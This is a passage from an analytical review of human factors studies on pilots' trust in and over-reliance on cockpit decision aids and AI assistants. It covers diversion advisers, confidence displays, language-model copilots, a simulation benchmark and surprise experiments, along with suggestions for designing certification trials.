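The numbers are less conclusive than the paper suggests. It ends by citing the system's ability to make 40 per cent of pilots choose a poor plan, but one pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion, so the automatic advice accounts for at most 30 percentage points. With ten pilots in each group, a difference as large as one against four would arise about three times in ten if the version had no effect. The evidence from the first problem is statistically much stronger, although nobody chose a bad route there.

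The suggestions also had benefits. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel than going north. Three of those ten hadn't checked the winds. Nine of the ten pilots who could request routes and all ten who received automatic suggestions went north.

The most useful lesson for the Salzburg trial is to give the correct airport a visible drawback. If Munich has clear weather and a long runway, a crew that considers it will probably choose it. If it also has a rough approach or a long queue of aircraft, testers can see whether the crew rejects it for that one fault and returns to Salzburg by default. Layton and colleagues suggest that a planning system could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot must compare them. They also warn that pilots may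 then focus on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

### Status displays and command displays

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two kinds of decision aid in simulated icing encounters. A status display shows the pilot a condition, and a command display shows what to do about it. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a wrong instruction can make the situation worse.

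In the experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

Accurate information from either a status display or a command display helped pilots handle icing. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid. Sarter and Schroeder found that the drop in performance was especially large with command displays and with unfamiliar icing. They recommend that designers of high-risk systems prefer status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

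When a status display shows ice on the tail, the pilot has to recall what to do about it, and may notice along the way that the aircraft isn't behaving as expected. A command display shows the pilot what to do, so the pilot can act without forming a view about the ice. This is an advantage if the command is right and time is short.

Whether status displays are better overall depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious its errors are. The following percentages are invented.

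| Approaches handled well | No aid | Status display | Command display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Aid is wrong | 60 | 50 | 30 |

With these figures, the command display gives better average results once the aid is right more than 80 per cent of the time. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, pilots would handle about 82 per cent of approaches well with commands and 79 per cent with status reports. Even then, the status display would be safer if a badly handled approach did about five times as much harm when the aid was wrong as when it was right. Sarter and Schroeder's recommendation is therefore a sensible precaution, but a manufacturer could reasonably argue for commands where errors are rare and easy to recover from.

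An assistant that says only "Salzburg" works much like a command display, while one that also shows the airport's runway, hospital and forty-minute-old weather report is closer to a status display. Developers choosing between them should test both with wrong information, because the difference may be small when the information is right. The trial also needs an airport that the crew seldom uses, because familiarity matters here too, and pilots who fly to Salzburg every week may know how quickly its weather changes.

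### Showing the aid's confidence

A status display still doesn't show whether the reported status is correct. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that operators often know only an aid's overall reliability, which makes it hard to decide whether to follow it in a particular case. They tested giving pilots continually updated confidence information for a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing.

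Slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) describe a trend display that showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Trust was better calibrated with this display than with information about overall reliability alone.

Suppose an aid is right eight times in ten, and it reports ice on the tail. A pilot who knows only that average has as much reason to follow this report as any other. If the pilot would do worse without the aid, the best policy is to follow every report, including the two in ten that are wrong.

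Now suppose the display shows unusually low confidence in this report. The pilot then has reason to compare the report with the airspeed and the feel of the controls before acting. If the pilot does act on it and confidence falls further, the pilot has reason to reconsider while there is still time to try the opposite response. If confidence is high on the next approach, the pilot can follow the aid without much checking. In Lee and See's terms, the display improves the resolution of the pilot's trust, even if the average level of trust stays the same.

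All of this depends on the displayed confidence being accurate. An assistant using a forty-minute-old weather report may show high confidence in Salzburg because the storm isn't in the report. Displaying a percentage would then make the crew less likely to check, and displaying the report's age would be much more useful. If the only wrong recommendation comes with low confidence, the trial mainly shows that pilots can read the display, so testers should include a wrong recommendation with high confidence and a correct one with low confidence.

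Later findings are mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites one study in which showing high uncertainty in a system's inputs considerably lowered people's trust, and another in which a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people also knew the system's overall accuracy. These results may differ from those of the icing experiment because pilots in an icing encounter can watch the confidence change and feel how the aircraft responds, whereas a single percentage beside a finished answer gives them much less information.

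Confidence information doesn't have to be displayed constantly. The NDIA slides also describe work by Okamura and Yamada, who recommend prompting people only when their trust clearly needs correcting. Every type of prompt they tried improved calibration compared with no prompt. To do this in a cockpit, the system would have to detect that the crew was trusting it too much, which would require some independent sign that its advice was doubtful.

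### Competing explanations

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. This account fits the gauge experiment well, but it fits the flight-planning experiment less well unless "attention" includes what people do with information after looking at it. All the pilots in the flight-planning experiment displayed the radar, and most of those who received the poor suggestion considered alternatives, but they had difficulty weighing the evidence.

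Time pressure probably contributes to errors with fire warnings and icing, but it can't be the whole explanation. Some of the flight-planning pilots tried six routes before settling on one, so they evidently had time to think, yet pilots in all three groups still made poor choices.

In other cases people may lack the evidence or knowledge to check the advice. The larger losses with unfamiliar icing suggest this, because a pilot who doesn't know what a condition feels like has little basis for contradicting the aid. A lack of evidence or knowledge doesn't explain the missed gauge faults, because the drifting pointer was on the screen and people found it easily when they had nothing else to do.

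These explanations call for different remedies, and testers can help to separate them by changing one part of the Salzburg scenario for some crews.

| Change to the scenario | If more crews then reject Salzburg, the likely problem was |
|---|---|
| Remove the radio calls and cabin messages | Competing demands on attention |
| Give the crew ten more minutes before it must turn | Time pressure |
| Show the current radar picture beside the recommendation | Evidence that was missing or hard to find |
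| Show Salzburg and Munich side by side with the same details for each | A poor comparison of the options |
| Let the crew see the assistant make an unrelated mistake earlier | An expectation that the assistant would be right |

A certification trial is unlikely to have enough crews to test all five changes. A developer could use early evaluations to find the one or two that matter and keep the certification trial for the improved design.

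### Training, accountability and a second pilot

The 2010 review concludes that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices. It also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is awkward for regulators and pilots' associations, which both rely on training to keep crews critical of AI.

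Training may reduce overreliance on automation even if it cannot prevent it. In the gauge experiment, people received a general warning that the software was imperfect, but those with constant reliability still missed many of its failures. Flying experience is not a safeguard either, since Layton and colleagues saw no apparent relationship between their pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done. Teaching crews about a particular weakness, such as old weather data, may work better than a general warning. A manufacturer that relies on such training in its safety case should show its effect by comparing crews with and without it.

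Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, and found no significant effect. Regardless of condition, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling responsible may make pilots careful, but it is equally possible that careful pilots describe themselves as responsible, especially since the researchers found the pattern only in a later analysis. A briefing that reminds pilots they are responsible for the flight is therefore weak evidence that they will check the assistant.

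According to the review, automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. Two pilots who read the same recommendation from the same screen may make the same mistake. The second pilot is better protection if he or she has checked another source first. For example, the first officer could read the radar and call Salzburg while the captain opens the assistant's display.

Layton and colleagues suggest a similar check between the cockpit and the ground, in which the crew reviews routes proposed by an airline dispatcher, or the dispatcher reviews the crew's. Their group repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Participants again used the planning system themselves, so the study doesn't test whether a pilot and a dispatcher would catch each other's errors.

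A manufacturer that counts the first officer as an independent check on the diversion assistant therefore needs trials with complete crews, including some in which the captain has already accepted the assistant's recommendation of the wrong airport.

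## Trials of AI advisers and assistants with pilots

In most of the recent trials of cockpit AI assistants, researchers wanted to know whether pilots liked a prototype, whether it saved them time, or whether explanations made them trust it more. Unlike the older experiments, these trials weren't designed to show what pilots do when the automation is wrong. The clearest exception is a German study of diversions, in which the researchers planted a poor recommendation and counted how many pilots followed it.

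### NASA's diversion adviser

In 2007 NASA began work on the Emergency Landing Planner, a cockpit aid that found routes for aircraft with fires, physical damage or failed controls. Between 2013 and 2017 NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which also covered bad weather and medical emergencies. This system was for a ground station, where one person might look after dozens of aircraft.

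In *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, Lyons, Sadler and colleagues had 13 commercial pilots land several aircraft at once with the help of an automated aid. They compared the existing display with one that added a numerical estimate of how likely an option was to succeed, and with one that explained the logic behind the recommendation. An earlier study on simpler equipment had found that such explanations helped, and the researchers wanted to know whether they would still help under time pressure and in a more complex task.

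In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues examined pilots' reliance on the Flight Planner as well as their trust in it. This is better than asking about trust alone, but more agreement with the adviser helps only if pilots still reject its bad recommendations.

The NASA work also differs from an airline diversion in that one person has to find airports for several aircraft at once and isn't on board any of them. That person has little time to check any one recommendation, so an explanation could matter more to them than to a captain who can look at the radar and call the controller.

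### DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System as a platform for research on AI in the cockpit. DLR first tested it in emergencies, where it rated alternate airports. In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) extended it to ordinary flights. She reasoned, in part, that pilots who see the system only in an emergency have no experience by which to judge its advice.

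Her version monitored the route and the destination and displayed messages as information, notifications or warnings. The AI to do this didn't exist yet, so she scripted the messages with help from two pilots and an aerospace engineer.

Eighteen pilots used the system in an A320 simulator with flat-panel displays. In one scenario, near the end of a flight from Dublin to Munich, the crosswind at Munich rose above the company's limit. In the other, near the start of a flight from Madrid, snow threatened to close both of Munich's runways. Only nine of the pilots could open pages with explanatory details, such as the source of the data and the factors behind an airport's rating. Ternus matched the two groups of nine by age and by their attitudes towards AI.

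| Average rating | With explanations, first and second scenario | Without explanations, first and second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Human-Computer Trust scale (1 to 5) | 3.37, 3.43 | 3.24, 3.26 |
| SHAPE trust index (seven-point scale) | 4.50, 4.67 | 4.04, 4.37 |
| "I have enough information to trust the system adequately" (paraphrased) | 3.11, 3.78 | 2.67, 2.67 |

The only statistically significant difference in trust was in the last row, in the second scenario. Ternus compared the groups on many scales and questions, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. On one general question about trust, the two groups had the same average score both times.

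There are still reasons to take the difference seriously. Several pilots forgot that they could open the explanations, and two of the three whose ratings shifted noticeably had started using them only in the second scenario, after a reminder. In the other group, four pilots asked for the original data unprompted. I think the explanations most likely left pilots about as trusting as before but made them feel better able to judge how far to trust.

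The study couldn't test whether they really were better equipped, since none of the messages Ternus lists was meant to mislead. She also excluded one pilot's data because the display malfunctioned during the session. This was reasonable because the other pilots had a working display, but it removed a rare case of a pilot seeing the system go wrong. One participant expected such cases to matter a good deal. He thought a pilot would consider the system very good after three good experiences and would question it all the more after two bad ones.

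The pilots' comments are useful for designing explanations. They wanted to know where the data, especially weather data, came from and when the system had received it. They were much less sure how a confidence level would help them, although displaying one had helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment.

Some pilots who weren't given explanations wanted to ask air traffic control whether the reported turbulence was real. Pilots who can open a page with a convincing source may no longer ask, a possible drawback of explanations that the trial wasn't set up to measure. Asking would be the better check if the page and the recommendation came from the same outdated report.

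Sixteen of the 18 pilots said they would use the system regularly, but most thought a notice about air taxis flying far below them was irrelevant, and several found the pop-up messages distracting. Pilots would probably get tired of such messages, and after a few weeks they might start dismissing them without reading them. The trial had only two scenarios in one session, so it can't show whether this would happen.

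### Recommending an airport or helping the pilot choose one

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. The pilots talked more often about whether AI could cope when a flight stopped going to plan than about its trustworthiness. They worried about "clumsy automation", which saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot. One had tried a research prototype and said he would have thrown it off the flight deck if it had been a human co-pilot.

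Two of the interviewers later worked on *Beyond Recommendations*, the study of 32 airline pilots and a diversion adviser. They suspected that recommendations themselves were the problem. Many airlines teach their pilots to make decisions with the FOR-DEC method, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, with a pause before the decision. An assistant that begins by recommending a diversion to Salzburg starts at the fourth step, the decision. The pilot then has to work backward from Salzburg, looking for something wrong with it, instead of starting from the facts.

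The alternative, continuous support, was a table of nearby airports that marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red during normal flight. In an emergency, it adjusted the marks to the kind of emergency, but it never recommended an airport. Eight pilots used this version, eight used one that recommended up to three airports once an emergency had begun, eight used a combination of the two, and eight used a plain table without marks or recommendations.

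In the heart-attack scenario, the adviser recommended Casablanca, which the focus group had disliked. All but one of the 32 pilots chose it. Seven of the eight pilots in the comparison group, who had the plain table, also chose Casablanca, which suggests that the pilots were not over-relying on the adviser. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro, and the pilots thought that decisive for a patient with a suspected heart attack.

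The last scenario tested whether pilots relied too much on the adviser. Hamburg had closed, and the adviser recommended Hanover without taking into account how many other aircraft would go there.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
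| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between six pilots and one is the best evidence so far that a modern diversion adviser can draw airline pilots towards a poor choice. If the recommendations had no effect, a difference that large in either direction would arise about four times in a hundred. (The researchers reported two in a hundred because they tested only for an increase.)

It is less clear that the recommendations stopped pilots from thinking about traffic. Two pilots with the plain table also failed to mention it, but they avoided the problem by luck because they chose Berlin for being closer. Five pilots with the table gave traffic as a reason, against two with the recommendations, a difference that could easily be chance. The recommendations may mainly have made Hanover the obvious choice for pilots who hadn't thought about traffic. Of the three pilots who ignored the recommendations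 and came up with their own options, two thought of it.

The evidence that continuous support is safer is weak. The number fell from six pilots to three when it was added to recommendations, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about three times in ten. Continuous support also marked the slightly wet runway at Berlin in red, although pilots considered it perfectly usable. When they used the plain table, pilots commented on the wet runway briefly or not at all, but many found the red mark hard to ignore, and one admitted to looking at Hanover partly because of it. An assistant can therefore steer pilots towards an airport without ever recommending one.

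Continuous support had a clearer effect on speed. After the engine failure in the first scenario, pilots with continuous support decided on average 99 seconds faster than those with the plain table, and pilots with both continuous support and recommendations decided 119 seconds faster. Recommendations alone saved about 85 seconds, though this result was statistically borderline. In the last scenario, which had no time pressure, the versions didn't differ clearly.

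Pilots with continuous support may have been faster partly because they did some of the work before timing began. The researchers started the clock when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode, and by then these pilots had already been looking at the airports. Looking early helps if pilots have time to spare, but on a busy flight they might not look at the table beforehand, and they would lose part of the advantage.

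When pilots asked for explanations, they mostly wanted to know what the figures included, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Seventeen pilots asked questions like these, while only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport. These questions and the DLR pilots' requests for sources and times suggest that developers should explain the inputs before they explain the model.

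The study left out the second pilot. One participant compared the problem to a captain who announces a favourite airport and then asks whether the first officer minds. He thought captains should let the other pilot speak first. Some participants suggested that the assistant should show its recommendation only after the crew had chosen. A trial with complete crews could compare this with showing the recommendation immediately.

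### JARVIS and HAIKU

The EU-funded JARVIS project has developed digital assistants for pilots, air traffic controllers and airport operators. Collins Aerospace and Boeing built the pilot assistant, AIR-DA. DLR tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator from 29 September to 30 October 2025, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

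Each pilot flew three situations, once with AIR-DA and once without. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA followed the radio conversation with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. In cruise it supported situation awareness and decisions, and before landing it helped prepare the arrival. DLR tracked the pilots' eye movements, recorded their strategic decisions, studied their workload and situation awareness, and asked them about trust afterwards.

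These measures are stronger than those in the earlier DLR study because the eye tracking and the decisions could show whether pilots looked at another source before accepting a suggestion. CORDIS gives no results, since the project team was still evaluating the data, and doesn't mention any planted errors. The taxi phase would suit a planted error well. If AIR-DA showed a clearance meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign, testers could see whether the pilot relied on the display or on what the controller had said.

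Because each pilot flew every situation twice, the comparison suits workload and eye movements better than reactions to a surprise.

HAIKU's two cockpit prototypes, FOCUS for startled pilots flying alone and COMBI for diversions, are at an earlier stage. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* mentions simulations of such prototypes with licensed pilots, but its evidence about FOCUS and COMBI comes mostly from reviews of their design.

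FOCUS would be particularly hard to test. A startle typically disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, and FOCUS is meant to help during that time. If it pointed to the wrong instrument, a startled pilot would be less likely to notice. Testers would need to include wrong guidance, but they could probably startle each pilot properly only once.

### Assistants built on language models

At Stanford, Schlichting and colleagues tried an adviser with three professional pilots. The adviser uses GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. When the pilot asks a question or the aircraft issues a master warning, software collects the flight data and warning messages, finds the ten most relevant passages in the aircraft's manuals and other documents, and adds the weather and runways at nearby airports. The model then uses this information to write a short recommendation.

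The search is meant to make invented answers less likely by letting the model draw on the manual instead of its general knowledge, but it can only find information that has been put into the system. The pilots wanted the adviser to have more information about runway directions and official notices, which include runway closures. Without those notices, it could recommend an airport whose only suitable runway is closed and support the choice with accurate passages about landing distance. A future trial could use this as a realistic error.

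In one of the two scenarios, two hydraulic pumps failed as the aircraft approached Seattle in poor weather. The adviser recommended landing, because more systems might fail if the flight continued. To find out whether pilots judged this advice or simply followed it, the trial would have needed a similar failure in which the right decision was to break off the approach.

Schlichting and colleagues expect language models to be most useful in general aviation, which covers most private flying, because pilots there usually have less training than airline pilots. Less training also makes pilots less able to recognise a wrong answer, so the pilots who benefit most may also face the most risk. The team was already conducting a larger quantitative study in general aviation.

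Schlichting and others at Stanford have since worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on an AI "copilot" that runs on an iPad. FlightGlobal likens it to an advanced search function for manuals and emergency procedures that returns guidance within seconds. The researchers used a simulator for rare and complex emergencies, including failures that trigger further failures. For less dangerous scenarios, 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 business jet with and without the assistant. The researchers wanted to measure how it affected the way pilots managed their workload, made decisions and diagnosed ambiguous failures.

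Ambiguous failures are a good test because a crew that goes straight to the wrong checklist can make things worse. The results should therefore separate quick correct diagnoses from quick wrong ones. When FlightGlobal reported on the trial, the researchers were still analysing the data and planned to publish them in an academic paper.

Even good results would need a second trial with airline crews, because student test pilots are learning to look for faults.

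Other research examines how pilots should phrase requests to a language model. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests by two of its authors in which structured requests "improved task success by 64 per cent". The scenarios included a diversion with little fuel, a loss of communications and turbulence.

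The 64 per cent figure compares two average scores, 4.6 with structured requests and 2.8 without, not the number of tasks pilots completed. If the scale started at 1, as many do, subtracting 1 from each score would turn the same answers into a 100 per cent improvement. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants. Clear requests plausibly get better answers, but a pilot in an emergency may not have time to compose one, so an assistant that needs careful wording could fail when the pilot is busiest.

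### What a benchmark without pilots can measure

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on emergencies in two light aircraft, a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper. No pilots took part. Each model played the monitoring pilot in a simulated cockpit, where it could read instruments and set controls such as the fuel selector. The simulation restarted the engine only after the model had taken the necessary steps.

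The benchmark has 73 tasks and 259 safety rules, all based on the aircraft's handbooks. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and never breaks a safety rule. Breaking a rule fails the run even if the model later corrects the mistake. Every model attempted each task three times.

The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its runs. In another 24.7 per cent it broke no safety rule but left something undone, and in the remaining 2.7 per cent it broke a rule. It succeeded in all three runs on 53.4 per cent of the tasks. That share would have been about 38 per cent if its failures had been spread at random across tasks, so it failed more consistently on some tasks than on others. Across all the models, though, a model could carry out a step in one run and omit it in the next run of the same task.

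This inconsistency matters for trust because a pilot who has seen an assistant restart an engine correctly has reason to expect it to do so again, and may not notice a missing step. Yuan and colleagues also found that different models gave some of the same reasons for their wrong actions, which were sensible in general but conflicted with the handbook for that aircraft. Pilots may find such mistakes harder to catch than absurd ones.

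A better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a safer cockpit, because pilots behave differently depending on how good the assistant is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant fails in 27 per cent of emergencies, and pilots check it carefully and catch 90 per cent of the failures. An uncaught failure then occurs in 2.7 per cent of emergencies. An improved version fails in only 5 per cent, but pilots no longer check it closely and catch 40 per cent of its failures, so uncaught failures rise to 3 per cent of emergencies. A benchmark could measure only the assistant's failure rates, not how often pilots catch the failures.

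The score may also underestimate some products. Yuan and colleagues gave the models no emergency procedures and no way to look up a checklist, while the Stanford assistants search the manuals. The benchmark also doesn't involve an airliner, and its models operate the controls themselves, whereas an adviser at EASA's Level 1B leaves every action to the pilot.

Such a benchmark is probably most useful in a pilot trial as a source of errors. Testers can pick mistakes that several models made for plausible reasons, script them, and see which ones pilots catch. They can also leave out errors that models no longer make.

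### Trust curves drawn after the flights

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, studied trust in a system that flew the aircraft. The company Ribbit fitted a two-seat Challenger light aircraft with equipment that let it taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, with a safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground. Between 2021 and 2023 the aircraft collected about 200 hours of data.

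Two test pilots and three engineers who had taken part in these flights, which had not been planned as a study of trust, later watched the cockpit videos beside the flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's behaviour. They used these to estimate how much they had trusted the system at each moment, from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to let it continue, which the researchers call the trust threshold. The pilot takes over when trust is below this threshold.

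The curves fit what one would expect of a cautious crew. The threshold was low during taxi, higher during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and highest during landing. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the system kept flying more precisely than the pilot.

In tests that required rapid, rollercoaster-like movements, pilots accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew the system had finer control. During taxi, a pilot sometimes took over because the system drove too slowly, so a takeover does not always indicate distrust.

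Wang and colleagues treat the pilot's impatience as a rise in the trust threshold. But a higher threshold can then explain any takeover, whatever the pilot thought of the system. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure the threshold before the pilot acts.

The curves can't provide that test, because the participants drew them partly from the takeovers and body language they saw in the videos. If a pilot marks his trust as low because he sees himself reach for the switch, low trust will match takeovers whatever he felt at the time. Pilots can also misremember. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots recalled cues that had never been there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust after the event and plan studies designed for the purpose. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme at least recorded its signals while pilots were flying.

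The flights provided experience over several years, which simulator trials of assistants mostly lack. If the pilots had given a short rating after every flight, the campaign could have shown how trust changes over months of use.

### Research on flying with fewer pilots

Some of this work concerns future airliners with smaller crews. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would fly the take-off and landing, but one would rest during cruise while the other flew with the help of automation. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would operate the whole flight alone. DLR says the JARVIS trial will help show how far an assistant could support a pilot in either case.

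EASA's research on both ideas reached a negative conclusion in June 2025. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports EASA's finding that a level of safety equivalent to today's two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for extended minimum-crew operations. EASA wants new cockpit technology before anyone explores whether single-pilot operations are feasible. The unsolved problems include pilot incapacitation, fatigue, and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

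EASA's conclusion is about missing evidence, so it doesn't prove that flying with one pilot in cruise is less safe. It also gives little reason to reject an assistant that advises two pilots. But it does show that trials for reduced crews would have to test how well a pilot judges a recommendation a minute after waking up, which a daytime simulator session with an alert pilot can't measure. Testers could let a pilot sleep in the simulator building, wake the pilot for a simulated emergency, and have the assistant recommend the wrong airport.

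The second pilot is also hard to replace as a check on the assistant, because a lone pilot who fails to notice that a recommendation is wrong has no colleague to catch the error.

Communications of the ACM also describes work at Cranfield University on pilots' reactions to sudden events. A colleague can often recognise that a pilot is startled and talk the pilot through it. Researchers are studying whether sensors for facial temperature, gaze and speech could help an AI system do the same, but the work is at a very early stage. The European Cockpit Association welcomed EASA's conclusion and expects manufacturers and airlines to return to the idea of removing a pilot, because it would save money.

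### Wrong advice, surprise and repeated use

The trials differ most in whether pilots ever had a reason to reject the assistant's advice. In the table, "surprise" means an event the pilots did not know about beforehand, and "repeated exposure" means how much experience they gained with the system.

| Trial | Wrong advice | Surprise | Who took part | Repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR advisory system (Ternus) | None planned | Unannounced weather and runway problems | 18 pilots | Two scenarios in one session |
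| Diversion adviser (*Beyond Recommendations*) | One poor recommendation, in the last scenario | Unannounced emergencies; pilots knew the AI used only the data in its table | 32 airline pilots | Three scenarios in one session |
| JARVIS (CORDIS) | None described | None described | 21 commercial pilots | Three situations with the assistant |
| Stanford language-model adviser (Schlichting and colleagues) | None planned | Sudden technical failures | Three professional pilots | Two scenarios |
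| Stanford and US Air Force (FlightGlobal) | None described | Ambiguous failures | 24 student test pilots | Flights with and without the assistant |
| Optionally piloted aircraft (Wang and colleagues) | None planned | None planned; the crew rehearsed each test in simulation | Two test pilots and three engineers | About 200 hours of data over three years |

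## How behaviour in tests compares with behaviour in service

Cockpit AI assistants haven't yet been in service long enough to compare their service record with their trials. Older equipment has, including stall warnings, the trim automation of the Boeing 737 MAX and collision-avoidance systems. Its record can show how pilots' behaviour changes when nobody has told them what is coming, and whether pilots in service did what manufacturers had expected. But these older systems follow rules written by engineers, so their record can't show how often an assistant trained on data will be wrong or how strange its mistakes will be.

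### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in a form they hadn't met before.

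A trial that used only the practised versions would have given these pilots a perfect score. The same thing could happen with the diversion assistant if the training and the trial both use an old weather report. Crews may catch the old report every time, yet miss a runway closure that isn't on the assistant's equally old list of closures.

The 747 pilots could have had trouble for two reasons. Casner stresses that people in drills know "exactly what's coming and when", which suggests that surprise was the problem. Geven stresses that pilots seldom practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take, and a pilot could lack that skill even when expecting trouble. In a trial of the assistant, testers mainly have to hide the timing of the error if surprise matters most, but they also have to vary its form if recognition matters most.

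### The same stall with and without warning

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment that better isolated the effect of expectation. Twenty airline pilots recovered from the same aerodynamic stall twice in a moving simulator. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

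The pilots first had a briefing and practised eight recoveries. In the anticipated condition, they knew that they would stall when they crossed a landmark. In the surprise condition, they believed that the stall exercises were over and that they were now judging illusions of motion. Just before the landmark, the experimenter asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so they were looking away from the flight instruments when the stall began. Half the pilots had the surprise condition first.

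Landman and colleagues checked pilots against four criteria from the standard stall recovery: disengaging the automatic throttle early, lowering the nose before doing anything else, not pulling up so soon that the stall warning returned, and using the pitch trim. Six pilots met as many criteria when surprised as when warned, another six met one fewer, three met two fewer, five met three fewer, and none met more. If surprise made no difference, the 14 pilots whose results changed would all change in the same direction about once in 8,000 experiments.

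The drop was large, about a third of all the criteria, but its practical importance is less certain. Every pilot recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit. Landman and colleagues also admit that some pilots fell short even when they expected the stall, so the practice session had not made them fully proficient, and the drop might have been smaller among better-trained pilots.

Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, objects that the pilots were distracted as well as surprised, so the distraction could explain their mistakes. This is a fair criticism if the experiment is used as evidence about surprise alone. It matters less for designing a trial of the assistant, because unexpected events in flight often happen while pilots are busy with something else. Several pilots in the experiment called the distraction realistic.

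In Kinney's own simulator experiments, students and general aviation pilots also performed worse when an engine failure or stall was unexpected. Their eye movements suggested that their attention narrowed to a few things after the engine failure, while in the stall they seemed not to recognise what was happening. Performance didn't differ significantly between students, less experienced pilots and commercially licensed pilots, so long experience may not protect a test crew from the effect.

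### Startle, surprise and bad advice

Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, distinguish surprise from startle, although people in aviation often use the words interchangeably. Startle is an automatic bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and perceives. Pilots can be surprised without being startled, for instance by a subtle automation failure. The review cites a count of voluntary US safety reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 mentions of surprise and 134 of startle. Such reports can't give the true rate of either, but they suggest that trials with bangs and alarms test the less common reaction.

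Startle seems to slow thinking. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots with stronger startle responses took longer to respond to a secondary listening task. Kinney, however, found no link between higher arousal and worse flying. Both findings can be true if pilots neglect a minor task to concentrate on flying.

Wrong advice from the assistant might not startle or surprise the pilots. A stalling aircraft usually warns them by shaking the control column, but a recommendation to divert to Salzburg looks the same whether the weather report behind it is fresh or 40 minutes old. The stall experiments are therefore weak evidence of whether a crew will accept the recommendation. They are better evidence of how the pilots will react 15 minutes later, when the storm appears ahead and they have to abandon a plan they thought was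 settled.

### What a predictable test leaves out

Landman (2018) points out that pilots' regular checks have to use standardised and therefore fairly predictable scenarios. Her experiment compared predictable training with more varied and unpredictable training. The varied training helped pilots when they later met an unexpected situation, but the groups didn't differ significantly in the control tests. An examiner who saw only the control tests would have had no reason to prefer either kind of training.

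The same could be true of two training courses for the diversion assistant. Crews from both might do equally well on a checklist of known limitations, and only an unannounced error would show which course had taught its crews to notice when something was wrong.

Small differences in how pilots practise can also affect their later behaviour. Landman (2023) describes two groups of 20 airline pilots who trained for stalls in a moving simulator. One group brought the aircraft into the stall themselves and felt it develop. The other started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it restarted. In a surprise test afterwards, the first group lowered the nose less aggressively and felt more time pressure, though it seemed somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall. *Negative transfer of training* warns that stalls pilots start at their own pace in a simulator may differ too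 much from those that surprise them in service.

Similarly, pilots who have only practised opening the assistant's list of airports when they are ready may feel rushed when a recommendation appears during a radio call.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

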